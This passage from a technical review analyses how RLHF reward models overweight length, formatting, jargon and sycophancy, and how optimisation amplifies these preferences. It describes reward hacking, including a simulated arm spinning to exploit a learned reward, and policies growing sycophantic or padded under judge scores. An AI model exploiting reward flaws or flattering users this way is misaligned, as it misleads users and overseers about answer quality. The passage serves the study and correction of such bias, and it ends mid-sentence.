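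If the preference for padding changed with the labels but not the base model, the labels would be the likely source. If it changed with the base model, the likely source would be pretraining or the base model's later training. If all nine combinations favoured padding more than the human labellers did, the cause could be a bias that the base models share or something in reward-model training. Repeating the test with base models from before and after their own preference training would help narrow down the cause.

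## What happens when responses go beyond the range seen in training?

A cue that barely affects a reward model's scores for ordinary responses can alone determine how the model ranks extreme ones, even though the model's weights have not changed. Training a policy on these scores makes extreme responses more common, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest. But this training can also make the policy act constantly on a slight preference that the reward model learned accurately, so a policy that becomes long-winded is not by itself evidence of a faulty reward model.

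### A small weight times a large cue

In the simplest case, a cue's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its size. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 100 tokens. If one of two equally good answers is 100 tokens longer, its predicted chance of winning is 52.5%. If it is 3,000 tokens longer, it gains 3 points and its predicted chance rises to 95%. Length now outweighs most differences in quality, although its weight hasn't changed. If no training pair differed by close to 3,000 tokens, no label contradicted this prediction, and testing the model on pairs like those in training wouldn't reveal the problem.

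*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer network with ReLU units quickly becomes linear outside the training range, along any direction from the origin. If people like more detail up to a point and then like it less, and the training data stops before that point, such a network will not predict the change. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the theorem does not automatically cover the smoother units common in practice. Although one of these, GELU, is nearly flat for very negative inputs and nearly linear for very positive ones, the GELU network tested in the paper diverged in both directions instead of leveling off in one.

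A language-based reward model is further from the simple case because its input is tokens, not a length value to multiply. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a flexible curve to the relation between length and score. The score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, after which the curve was much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. The curve shows averages over ordinary answers, so it mixes the effects of length and content. Still, if a reward model extrapolates in a straight line, it continues the slope at the edge of its training range, not the average slope. A model with this curve might therefore give very long answers no extra credit.

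There is also some evidence that reward models stay accurate on answers of unfamiliar length. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, sorted 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained two kinds of judge on each group. For reward models, which give each answer a score, accuracy on long answers hardly depended on the training group. It mattered more for language models trained to write out a verdict, which tended to do better after training on longer answers. The researchers also inserted errors into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model detected the errors about equally well at every length, while GPT-4o did worse on longer answers.

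Neither result rules out a preference for length. In the error test, the two answers in each pair were about equally long, so any bonus for length would cancel out. In the main benchmark, the preferred answers averaged 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741, so a bonus for length would have helped identify the preferred answers.

A reward model also has to extrapolate when no single feature of a response is extreme but the combination is rare in its training data. The padded answers in the five-cue study were probably not unusually long, but ordinary training data may contain few answers of that length with so little information.

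### The arm that learned to spin

Tien and colleagues give the clearest example of a small weight with a large effect. They trained reward networks on comparisons of simulated robot movements. In their reaching task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort the joints use. The network also received the joints' angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward. In the training movements, high speed and high reward went together slightly more often than not, and the network learned a slight positive weight on speed.

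The network judged 96.6% of new pairs of the same kind correctly, and it ranked an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target. But the policy trained on its scores folded the arm and spun it very fast. Joint speed can vary enormously, so spinning earned a high score even though the network gave speed a small weight.

| | Policy trained on the learned reward | Policy trained on the true reward |
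|---|---|---|
| Average learned reward | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Average true reward | −42.7 | −5.6 |

The first row shows that spinning scored far higher than reaching under the learned reward, so the policy had not simply failed to learn.

Besides rewarding speed, the network wrongly rewarded a larger gap between fingertip and target along one axis, and effort at one joint, which it should have penalized. Still, when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the policy improved drastically, and the more of those inputs they left in, the worse it did. This is good evidence that the irrelevant inputs caused the poor performance, though it doesn't separate the effect of speeds from that of angles. Because the network used a variant of ReLU, one would expect it to extrapolate in something close to a straight line.

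More comparisons of the same kind did not help much. Between the smallest dataset (780 comparisons) and the largest (52,326), the policy's success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, and its true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

Even a relevant cue can fail outside the range seen in training. In the feeding task, most training movements brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The policy trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

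Tien and colleagues then tried penalising movements that a second network could tell apart from the training data. This made performance worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the second network as well. They also labelled movements by the latest policy and added them to the training data, for 50 rounds. The policy still performed poorly, which is more surprising, because the new labels covered the very movements that the reward had misjudged. (They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and each round added only ten movements.)

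### How optimisation multiplies a small advantage

RLHF trains a policy to score highly but usually penalises it for moving too far from the policy it started as. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy maximises

average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting policy

where β is the strength of optimisation. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is its score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

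π(y) = π₀(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over its answers. Suppose the starting policy writes a strange answer one time in a million, and that answer scores 2 points more than a typical one. At a strength of 10, its probability relative to the typical answer grows by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Optimisation can therefore produce responses that were almost absent from the training data.

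Shapira and colleagues use this solution to work out how optimisation changes the frequency of any behaviour. Let g be 1 if an answer has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Their Theorem 1 says that

frequency after − frequency before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting policy's answers. The cue becomes more common exactly when answers that have it get a higher average value of e^(βr) than answers that don't. When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r), which is the basis of Theorem 2. Then only the average scores matter.

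Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are long, and the scores of long and short answers are distributed alike except that long answers score 0.20 higher. As calculated earlier, a perfect learner would give long answers this advantage if people chose them 55% of the time. Optimisation at a strength of 10 multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^(10 × 0.20), or 7.4. The odds were even, so long answers now make up 7.4/8.4, or 88%, of the total, even though the judge learned the 55% preference exactly.

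The next table gives the result for other strengths and starting frequencies. None of these strengths is unusual, since *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used strengths from 2 to 100.

| Frequency before | Strength 2 | Strength 10 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 36% |

Real training only approximates the best solution, so these figures are a guide to what the scores encourage. The approximation for weak optimisation is accurate at a strength of 2 but inaccurate at 10, where it predicts 100% in the first row.

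Developers can also leave the policy alone and use best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Theorem 3 gives the corresponding change:

frequency after − frequency before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. With N = 64, selection makes an answer at the 99th percentile about 34 times as likely as before, and a median answer has almost no chance of being selected.

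Best-of-N depends only on how answers rank, so the effect of a 0.20 advantage for long answers depends on how widely scores vary. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 64 raises the share of long answers from 50% to only about 62%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, nearly every selected answer is long. The spread of scores doesn't affect the trained policy in this example, but multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on it as multiplying the strength by ten.

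Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change, because a few very high scores dominate the average of e^(βr). Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for a few that score much higher. Suppose 1% of corrections score 3, and agreement and correction start out equally common. Agreement then rises to 70% at an optimisation strength of β = 1, but falls to 20% at β = 3. A cue's average advantage on ordinary answers may therefore be a poor predictor of how a strongly optimised policy behaves.

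### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?" Agreeing with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

They then split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher on average, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had.

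This result is partly built in, since selecting answers by a score favours those that score highly. The experiment also shows that a preference measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. The first set of answers came from separate instructions to agree or to correct, which may also have changed their tone and length. Shapira and colleagues did not control for either, so some of the score difference may reflect a preference for encouraging or confident answers.

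They also found that a policy trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the policy it started from. This comparison is weaker evidence about the judges, because the reward models that sorted the prompts may not have been the ones that trained this policy.

### What longer answers are evidence of

Many reports of length bias describe the policy's output. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), for example, found that a standard reinforcement learning method pushed answers towards the maximum length the model could generate, while a KL penalty kept them shorter. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy more than doubled the length of its answers. These results show how the policy changed when it was optimised against the judge's scores. To show that the judge went beyond its data, researchers need evidence about the judge itself,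 such as Singhal and colleagues' finding that a reward model could rely much less on length without losing accuracy.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results show how easily the two get mixed up. They trained policies to be helpful assistants, using reward models learned from human preferences. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share of lists rose to roughly 50% for several of the reward models. Readers could easily conclude that these reward models had developed a preference for lists that was absent from the data.

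The rise to 50% can't establish that the reward models overrated lists. The strength in this experiment was 20, and the policy presumably started near 8%, since it had learned to imitate the preferred answers. By the formula above, lists would need a score advantage of only 0.12 to reach 50%, which corresponds to people choosing the list 53% of the time. If lists were spread randomly over the pairs, a preference that slight would put lists in about 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones, both of which round to 8%. The reward models may still have overrated lists, especially if training stopped short of the best solution.

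Summaries changed in a similar way. When Eisenstein and colleagues optimised for summary quality, the average length doubled, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The policy also copied longer passages from the source, again exaggerating a slight preference in the data. In another task, the reward model checked whether a summary was consistent with its source and did not learn from preferences. Those summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Even a flawless consistency checker might lead to this, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

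### Judges that agree until the answers change

In the same study, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task, all trained on the same labels. These reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

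The reward models often disagreed on new summaries written by a policy. Two of the largest chose the same summary as the best of 16 only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% of the time if they came from the same one. Some of those choices must have been close, so a different winner doesn't always mean a serious disagreement. But the models' rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The preference labels did not determine how to score these summaries, and the scores depended partly on chance differences in pretraining.

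When reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. In one test, Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants on the smallest reward models and had a much larger reward model score the results. At a strength of 10, assistants trained on a single reward model scored 1.43 on average, and those trained on the average of five from different pretraining runs scored 1.51. At a strength of 40, the single-model score fell to −0.35, while the average of five from different runs still gave 1.22. The average of five from the same pretraining run gave only 0.04. Some later methods surveyed in *UMM-RM* (2025) save computing power by attaching several scoring layers to one shared network, which probably loses much of the benefit of averaging.

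Averaging did not stop the lists, though. With the group of five reward models that had different pretraining, the share of lists also rose to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the policy can move to answers so far from the training data that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong way. Their disagreement, which should serve as a warning, then disappears. The reward models may instead have agreed on lists because people really do like them slightly more. Asking people to compare the new answers could show whether the reward models were right or shared a mistake, which adding more reward models can't do.

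## Does the excess weight grow with model size?

The excess weight on length and formatting probably doesn't grow with model size, although nobody has measured the excess itself across sizes. In the best comparison, reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters learned from the same forum votes, and the larger ones relied on length and formatting less. But larger models also detect quality better, so a perfect learner with the same information would rely on length less too. Larger image classifiers have relied on weak cues more in some cases and less in others, depending mostly on how researchers trained them.

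### What "larger" can mean

Researchers use the word "scale" for several changes that could have different effects. A network can become deeper (more layers) or wider (more units in each layer). A developer can also start from a larger pretrained language model, which has more knowledge as well as more parameters, or keep the same model and train it on more preference data.

The main reason to expect larger models to do worse is that a network with more parameters can memorise more of the exceptions to a cue. Depth may matter separately, since Hermann and colleagues found more shortcut bias in deeper networks.

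Better perception of quality should have the opposite effect. If a larger judge perceives quality with a quarter of the noise variance of a smaller one, the right weight on length could fall from 0.16 to 0.06, as in the earlier calculation.

Total reliance and excess reliance can therefore move in opposite directions. If the larger judge actually gives length a weight of 0.10, it relies on length less than the smaller judge does, but 0.04 of that weight is excess, while the smaller judge has no excess.

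### Small and large image classifiers

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, ran the most controlled test of the effect of model capacity. They randomly divided the classes in an image collection into a positive half and a negative half, then inverted negative images more often than positive ones. This made inversion a cue to the label, even though it has nothing to do with what an image shows.

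Their measure of amplification compares a network's predictions with the true labels. Suppose 80% of the uninverted images and 20% of the inverted ones are positive. If a network classifies 85% of the uninverted images and 15% of the inverted ones as positive, the amplification is 0.05. If those figures are 75% and 25%, the amplification is −0.05, which means the network reduced the bias.

Hall and colleagues varied network capacity by changing depth from 8 to 110 layers, width from 4 to 64 channels, and weight decay (the penalty on large weights) over a thousandfold range. In all three cases, amplification was high in the weakest networks, fell as capacity grew, and then rose again.

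They suggest a different cause for each side of the V. A small network can't recognise the objects well, so it relies on inversion, which is easy to detect. A large network can recognise both, and it may use inversion to make its predictions more confident, which lowers the training loss. They tested the second idea by measuring overconfidence and found that it was only weakly related to amplification. Among the larger networks the two rose together, but among the smaller ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

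A perfect learner would also show the left side of the V, because inversion is worth using when the objects are hard to recognise. The right side is harder to justify, because accuracy kept rising with depth and width, and a perfect learner's verdicts should move closer to the true shares as its information improves. Similarly, the weight decay setting with the least amplification was stronger than the one with the highest accuracy. A developer who tunes a model only for accuracy could therefore end up with more amplification than necessary.

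Hall and colleagues also trained the 110-layer network on between a tenth and all of the images, keeping the number of updates the same. Amplification first rose with the amount of data, then fell. They suspect it was lower with very little data because the network memorised accidental patterns and never properly learned the cue.

The effect on bias depended throughout on how difficult the cue was relative to the class. Amplification was strongest early in training because the networks were then accurate on images that fitted the cue and very inaccurate on the exceptions. When the researchers swapped the roles, making inversion the class and the object the cue, the early networks dampened the bias instead. In another test, they overlaid two photographs, one showing the class and the other the cue. The networks dampened the bias when the cue photograph was faint and amplified it when it was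 dominant.

These results support the idea that an easily extracted cue gets more weight, but the V shape may not carry over to judges. The networks had no pretraining and trained for 500 passes through the data. The capacity results also come from cues that match the label 70% to 90% of the time, while the longer answer wins about 56% to 60% of pairs in most of the human preference data described earlier.

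### When larger classifiers failed on the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave a stronger warning about size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They compared small models with overparameterised ones, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They trained both with a reweighted loss, which counts rare examples more heavily so that every group has equal influence. The table shows the error rate in the worst-affected group, such as blond men in CelebA.

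| Data | Best small model | Overparameterised models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error fell as model size increased in all three cases, so a developer looking only at the average would have chosen the larger models. In the simulated data, the cue clearly caused the harm, because the harm disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue with noise.

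They attribute this to training favouring the solution that requires the least memorisation. In the simulation, the cue contradicted the label in 300 of 3,000 examples, whereas the best rule based only on the better but noisy features would get about 476 wrong. A model that used the cue therefore had fewer examples to memorise. Reweighting couldn't prevent this, because the max-margin solution is the same however heavily the loss counts each example.

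But without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every size, so ordinary small models relied on the weak cue too. The larger models only lost the benefit of reweighting.

This reliance may not have been excessive. For the simulated data in its original proportions, the best possible predictor combines the cue with the better features and gets about 54% of the exceptions wrong, compared with about 55% for the overparameterised models. The small models did better on the exceptions because reweighting trained them for a different mix of examples, in which the cue is useless. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly proves a trade-off in which some dependence on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training data.

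The memorisation argument also gives little reason to expect a problem with length. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers cues that fail at most once in 2,001 examples, and length fails far more often. A reward model that detected quality well enough to match 62% of the labels would also have fewer pairs to memorise than one that used only length.

### What pretraining changes

Developers don't usually reweight preference pairs to protect the exceptions to a cue, so ordinary training is the closer comparison. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training in several families of image networks and in BERT, varying depth and width separately. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones did neither better nor worse on the worst-affected group. Pretrained networks improved with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a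 dataset for classifying how two sentences are related, in which negation is the misleading cue. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had about 18% less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. On CelebA, size made little difference.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the benefit of size depends on whether and how the classes are balanced. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy rose with size, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 among those that didn't. With imbalanced classes or an unsuitable method, the trend was flat or negative, and it was worst for detecting toxic comments.

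Reward models resemble the balanced case in that neither class can outnumber the other, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and the Bradley–Terry loss treats both orders alike. Reward models also start from pretrained networks and often make a single pass through the data, which leaves less opportunity to memorise it. These features all make larger size less likely to be harmful, though LaBonte and colleagues' largest model was far smaller than most reward models.

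All three studies mainly measured worst-group accuracy, which can improve without any change in excess reliance. A larger network that recognises birds better will make fewer mistakes on unusual backgrounds even if it still gives the background somewhat too much weight. Hall and colleagues' measure comes closer to measuring reliance because it tracks how closely the verdicts follow the cue.

### Sycophancy in larger language models

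Research on sycophancy seems to suggest the opposite. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022, using automatically generated tests, that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) also found that sycophancy increased with model size, and with training to follow instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, which had that training, repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than the PaLM model it came from.

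These results concern models that write answers, not the judges that score them. A larger language model might agree with users more often because it is better at inferring what they think, or because developers optimised it harder against a judge's scores. Neither explanation would show that larger judges overrate agreement. Even for models that write answers, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the trend with size depends on the setting, and names model family, preference data and test design as possible confounds.

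Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. This finding doesn't establish a trend with model size. The closest evidence on size comes from Shapira and colleagues, who found that three reward models of different sizes favoured agreement about equally often. But these were separate public models, so their training may have differed too.

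Size might also help explain why the LLM judges in the five-cue study were more sycophantic than the reward models, but the two groups differed in training and task as well.

### Judges that learned from the same votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence, because they measure judges themselves and vary model size while holding the preference data fixed. They collected about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each pair contained two people's answers to the same question, and the answer with more net votes counted as preferred. They then trained reward models on three sizes of the same language model, Qwen2.5, with the same settings and a single pass through the pairs.

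For each pair in a validation set, they noted which answer was longer, which the voters preferred and which the reward model preferred. They then calculated the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Length correlated positively with the voters' preferences, but more strongly with the reward models' preferences. The same was true of markdown, the symbols that produce lists, headings and bold text, though its correlations were weaker than those for length. The correlations with the reward models' preferences tended to fall as the models grew and as they were trained on more data, but they stayed above the correlations with the voters' preferences.

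Wang and colleagues interpret the gap as over-reliance on style, which larger models and more data reduce. Very early in training, their model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% of pairs where the shorter answer had won. Accuracy stayed about the same on the first kind and slowly rose on the second. Hall and colleagues' image networks changed in a similar way during training.

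A perfect learner could produce the early figures too. In the StackExchange pairs Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. If the same was true here, the model was right on about 72% of all pairs and picked the longer answer in about 66%. By the formula for the optimal classifier, a perfect learner with that overall accuracy would be right on about 82% of the pairs the longer answer won and 58% of the others. The model's results were almost exactly the same.

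This calculation is sensitive to the share of pairs that the longer answer wins. If the share was only 55%, a perfect learner that was right on 82% of those pairs would be right on about 75% of the others, and the model's 57% would indicate large excess reliance on length. Whatever the share, a falling correlation with length doesn't prove that the excess fell. The larger models were also more accurate on the validation set, and a perfect learner relies less on length when it can detect more of what makes an answer good.

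The larger models also detected quality better in other tests. On questions with verifiable answers, such as maths and coding problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's predictions did not improve on any test set as training went on. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on a few and got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. But with more training data, all three models got better at spotting well-written answers that were wrong or off topic.

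### A judge can also rely on style too little

Wang and colleagues also compared the reward models with other raters. Because these raters might value style differently from StackExchange voters, they fitted

score = α × (difference in reward) + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

to each set of labels, where the Z's are the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. If a judge already gives style the weight that the raters do, the four extra terms add nothing. A positive β means that the judge gives that feature too little credit for those raters, and a negative one means too much.

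Adding the style terms improved predictions of Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, and it helped more as the reward models grew and were trained on more data. It made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose raters had detailed guidelines. Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger reward models had become more neutral about style than the Arena voters and GPT-4. If so, those models underweight style as predictors of Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, even if they still overweight it as predictors of StackExchange votes.

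The reward models' selections fit this interpretation. When each chose the best of 256 answers from the same chat model, the 72-billion-parameter model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one, and both picked shorter answers as their training progressed. This is good evidence that size affects a judge's choices, because both models chose from the same answers. But the answers differed in quality as well as length, so the larger model may have been better at recognising good short answers.

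### Why style-controlled accuracy doesn't settle it

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models on three standard preference datasets. The table shows results for versions that had not first trained on the StackExchange votes. The scores are style-controlled accuracy, which adjusts for differences in length and formatting. Each cell gives the smaller model's score, then the larger one's.

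| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.3% → 64.8% | 63.2% → 65.1% | 66.2% → 68.1% |
| Chat Hard (misleading answers) | 81.3% → 84.9% | 77.5% → 84.5% | 81.5% → 84.2% |
| RM-Bench chat (inserted errors) | 78.3% → 81.0% | 80.2% → 80.2% | 82.2% → 85.7% |
| OffsetBias (good-looking but wrong) | 78.9% → 83.1% | 81.7% → 87.3% | 83.4% → 87.9% |

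The larger model did at least as well as the smaller one in every comparison. On Arena votes, it gained at most two points with ten times as many parameters. Switching from HelpSteer2 to RLHFlow raised the same scores by about three points at either size, so the choice of data mattered at least as much as model size for Arena votes.

The gains under style control are evidence that the larger model recognizes substance better, but they don't show whether it relied on style less. Style control adjusts for as much of the effect of style as a simple formula can capture, so a judge with a strong preference for long answers and one with none could get the same score. To compare reliance, researchers would also need each model's fitted β's or a test on counterfactual pairs.

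In the same experiment, each judge also selected the best of 64 answers. The larger judge chose among answers from a 72-billion-parameter chat model and the smaller one among answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, so the difference between their results combines the effect of a larger judge with that of a better policy.

### Other comparisons of judges

The five-cue study included reward models with 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters, but Bharadwaj and colleagues report skew and miscalibration as averages over the four. Separate figures would not isolate the effect of size, because the 2- and 3-billion-parameter models are GRMs and the two larger ones are standard Skywork models. Each pair includes one model built on Gemma and one on Llama, so comparing models within either family would still mix size with training method.

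*One Bias After Another* tests a more closely matched pair, two Skywork reward models built on Qwen. The 8-billion-parameter model penalised wordy correct answers slightly more than the 0.6-billion-parameter one, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The larger model may also have been better at detecting any mistakes that rewriting the answers introduced.

There is a little evidence that larger reward models memorise more. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their 3-billion-parameter model memorised its training pairs slightly more than their 1-billion-parameter model and did not perform much better on unseen pairs. They draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

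### The missing experiment

A direct test would use one family of pretrained models in at least four sizes and train a reward model from each on the same human-labelled pairs. The researchers would repeat this with several amounts of data, because a larger model might need enough data before it relies less on length. They would also compare one pass through the pairs with many, to see whether memorisation matters, and repeat every combination with several random seeds.

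They would then measure how much each reward model relies on length, using counterfactual pairs judged by the same people who labelled the training data. To find out how much reliance is excess, they would need to estimate the best predictor for each size. One approximation is to freeze each trained network and fit a new scoring layer to a very large set of fresh labels from the same people. The new layer would have the same information available as the old one but much less opportunity to memorise individual pairs. The difference between the two layers' reliance on length would be an estimate of the excess. (It would miss any excess that comes from information the network discarded during training.)

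If larger models only detect quality better, both layers should rely less on length as size increases, and the difference between them should not grow. If larger models rely more on length because they memorise exceptions, the difference should grow with size, mainly after many passes through the data.

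## What do attempted corrections show about the cause?

Developers can weaken a reward model's preference for jargon or length fairly easily, either by training on about a thousand extra pairs or by adjusting the finished scores with simple arithmetic. This success is weak evidence about the cause, because a preference that came from the labels and one that came from pretraining could both respond to the same correction. Corrections often go too far, and some make the judge less accurate. These failures are more informative, because they suggest that the judge's reliance on length was partly useful.

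### Retraining against the cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the overweighting of each of their five cues by adding training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the cue and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They left the chosen answer unchanged and still labeled it as better. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each cue and trained the four reward models on them for three passes.

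Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one but gives jargon a bonus of 1.5 points. Once GPT-4o has filled the rejected answer with jargon, that answer scores 0.5 points above the chosen one. The loss is then high, and shrinking the bonus lowers it.

Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column is inferred by assuming that every changed verdict went against the cue.

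| Cue | Reward models choose the version with more of it | Disagreement with people | Changed verdicts that now match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | 88% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | 83% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | 61% |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | 27% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | 26% |

Only the changes in disagreement on vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero.

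Retraining seems to have acted much like a flat penalty on each cue, which helped where people dislike the cue and did harm where they like it or are divided. People reject jargon so often that changing verdicts at random, among the pairs where a reward model had chosen the jargon-heavy version, would have matched their preferences more than 80% of the time. The changes made by retraining matched 83% of the time. For length, they matched 61% of the time, compared with 44% to 58% for random changes. The reward models therefore chose padded answers less often but got little better at predicting which ones people would reject.

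One would expect these pairs to produce a flat penalty, because the version with the cue loses every time and a perfect learner would conclude that the cue is bad. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the worse results for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose responses with those cues no more often than people did.

The experiment shows that labels can quickly change how much a reward model relies on a cue. It also suggests that the original 80,000 pairs contained too few clear examples of a vague or jargon-heavy answer losing. It doesn't show that the original labels created the preference, because a thousand counterexamples might have reduced it just as much if it came from the base model. The experiment also had no comparison with reward models retrained on the same pairs without the added cue, so some of the change could come from the extra training.

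### How balancing the data overshoots

Balancing the data so that longer answers win half the time can create a preference for short answers. In the invented set of 1,000 pairs from the first section, this balancing means randomly discarding 400 of the 700 pairs that the longer answer won.

| Pairs in which… | Before: longer wins / shorter wins | After: longer wins / shorter wins |
|---|---|---|
| the longer answer has more correct facts | 600 / 0 | 257 / 0 |
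| the shorter answer has more correct facts | 0 / 200 | 0 / 200 |
| both have the same number | 100 / 100 | 43 / 100 |
| Total | 700 / 300 | 300 / 300 |

Before balancing, length did not improve the predictions of a judge that could count correct facts. After balancing, the shorter answer wins 70% of the ties, so a perfect learner would favour it, even though the labellers care only about correct facts. Balancing stops length from predicting the preferred answer on its own, but if good answers tend to be long, it also makes the shorter of two equally good answers more likely to be the preferred one. This may explain why some newer reward models penalise wordy correct answers.

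Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, used WebGPT to measure the downside of balancing the training data, comparing an ordinary reward model with three corrected ones. The first was trained on balanced data. The second, ODIN, learns separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score. The third, their own adaptive method, also learns two scores but predicts from the prompt how much the length score should count. The last column is inferred from the error rates, which imply that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of the test pairs.

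| Reward model | Accuracy | Wrong when people chose the longer answer | Wrong when people chose the shorter answer | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 74% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 60% |

Any correction that makes a judge choose long answers less often will tend to raise its error rate on pairs that the longer answer won and lower it on pairs that the shorter answer won. Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off with their own correction, and note that ranking by length alone would give perfect accuracy on the first group. Overall accuracy is therefore the better guide, and balancing lowered it by about three points. The smaller dataset can't be the whole reason, because ODIN used all the pairs and did even worse.

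The ordinary reward model may not have relied too much on length. The formula for the optimal classifier implies that one with 62% accuracy on this data would pick the longer answer in about 77% of pairs, slightly more often than the ordinary model did. If so, balancing removed a cue that the model needed because it was poor at detecting quality. The adaptive method's result is evidence against this, since it relied less on length and was slightly more accurate. But on two other base models, the adaptive method was 0.3 and 1.2 points less accurate than ordinary training. Balancing also lowered accuracy on both, by 3.6 and 5.7 points.

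The overshoot also affected the policies. The starting policy wrote 198 tokens on average. Training on the ordinary reward model raised the average to 261, and training on the balanced one cut it to 125. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's answers in 45% of comparisons and the balanced policy's in 25%, and the rest were ties, although GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers.

Balancing doesn't always do harm. On Stack, balancing weakened the link between length and score while accuracy stayed above chance. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the policy it started from, and those answers did better in comparisons. Singhal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggest that the Stack data contains other features that are easy to learn once length no longer helps.

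### Subtracting length from the score

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is a sum:

score = calibrated score + b(length)

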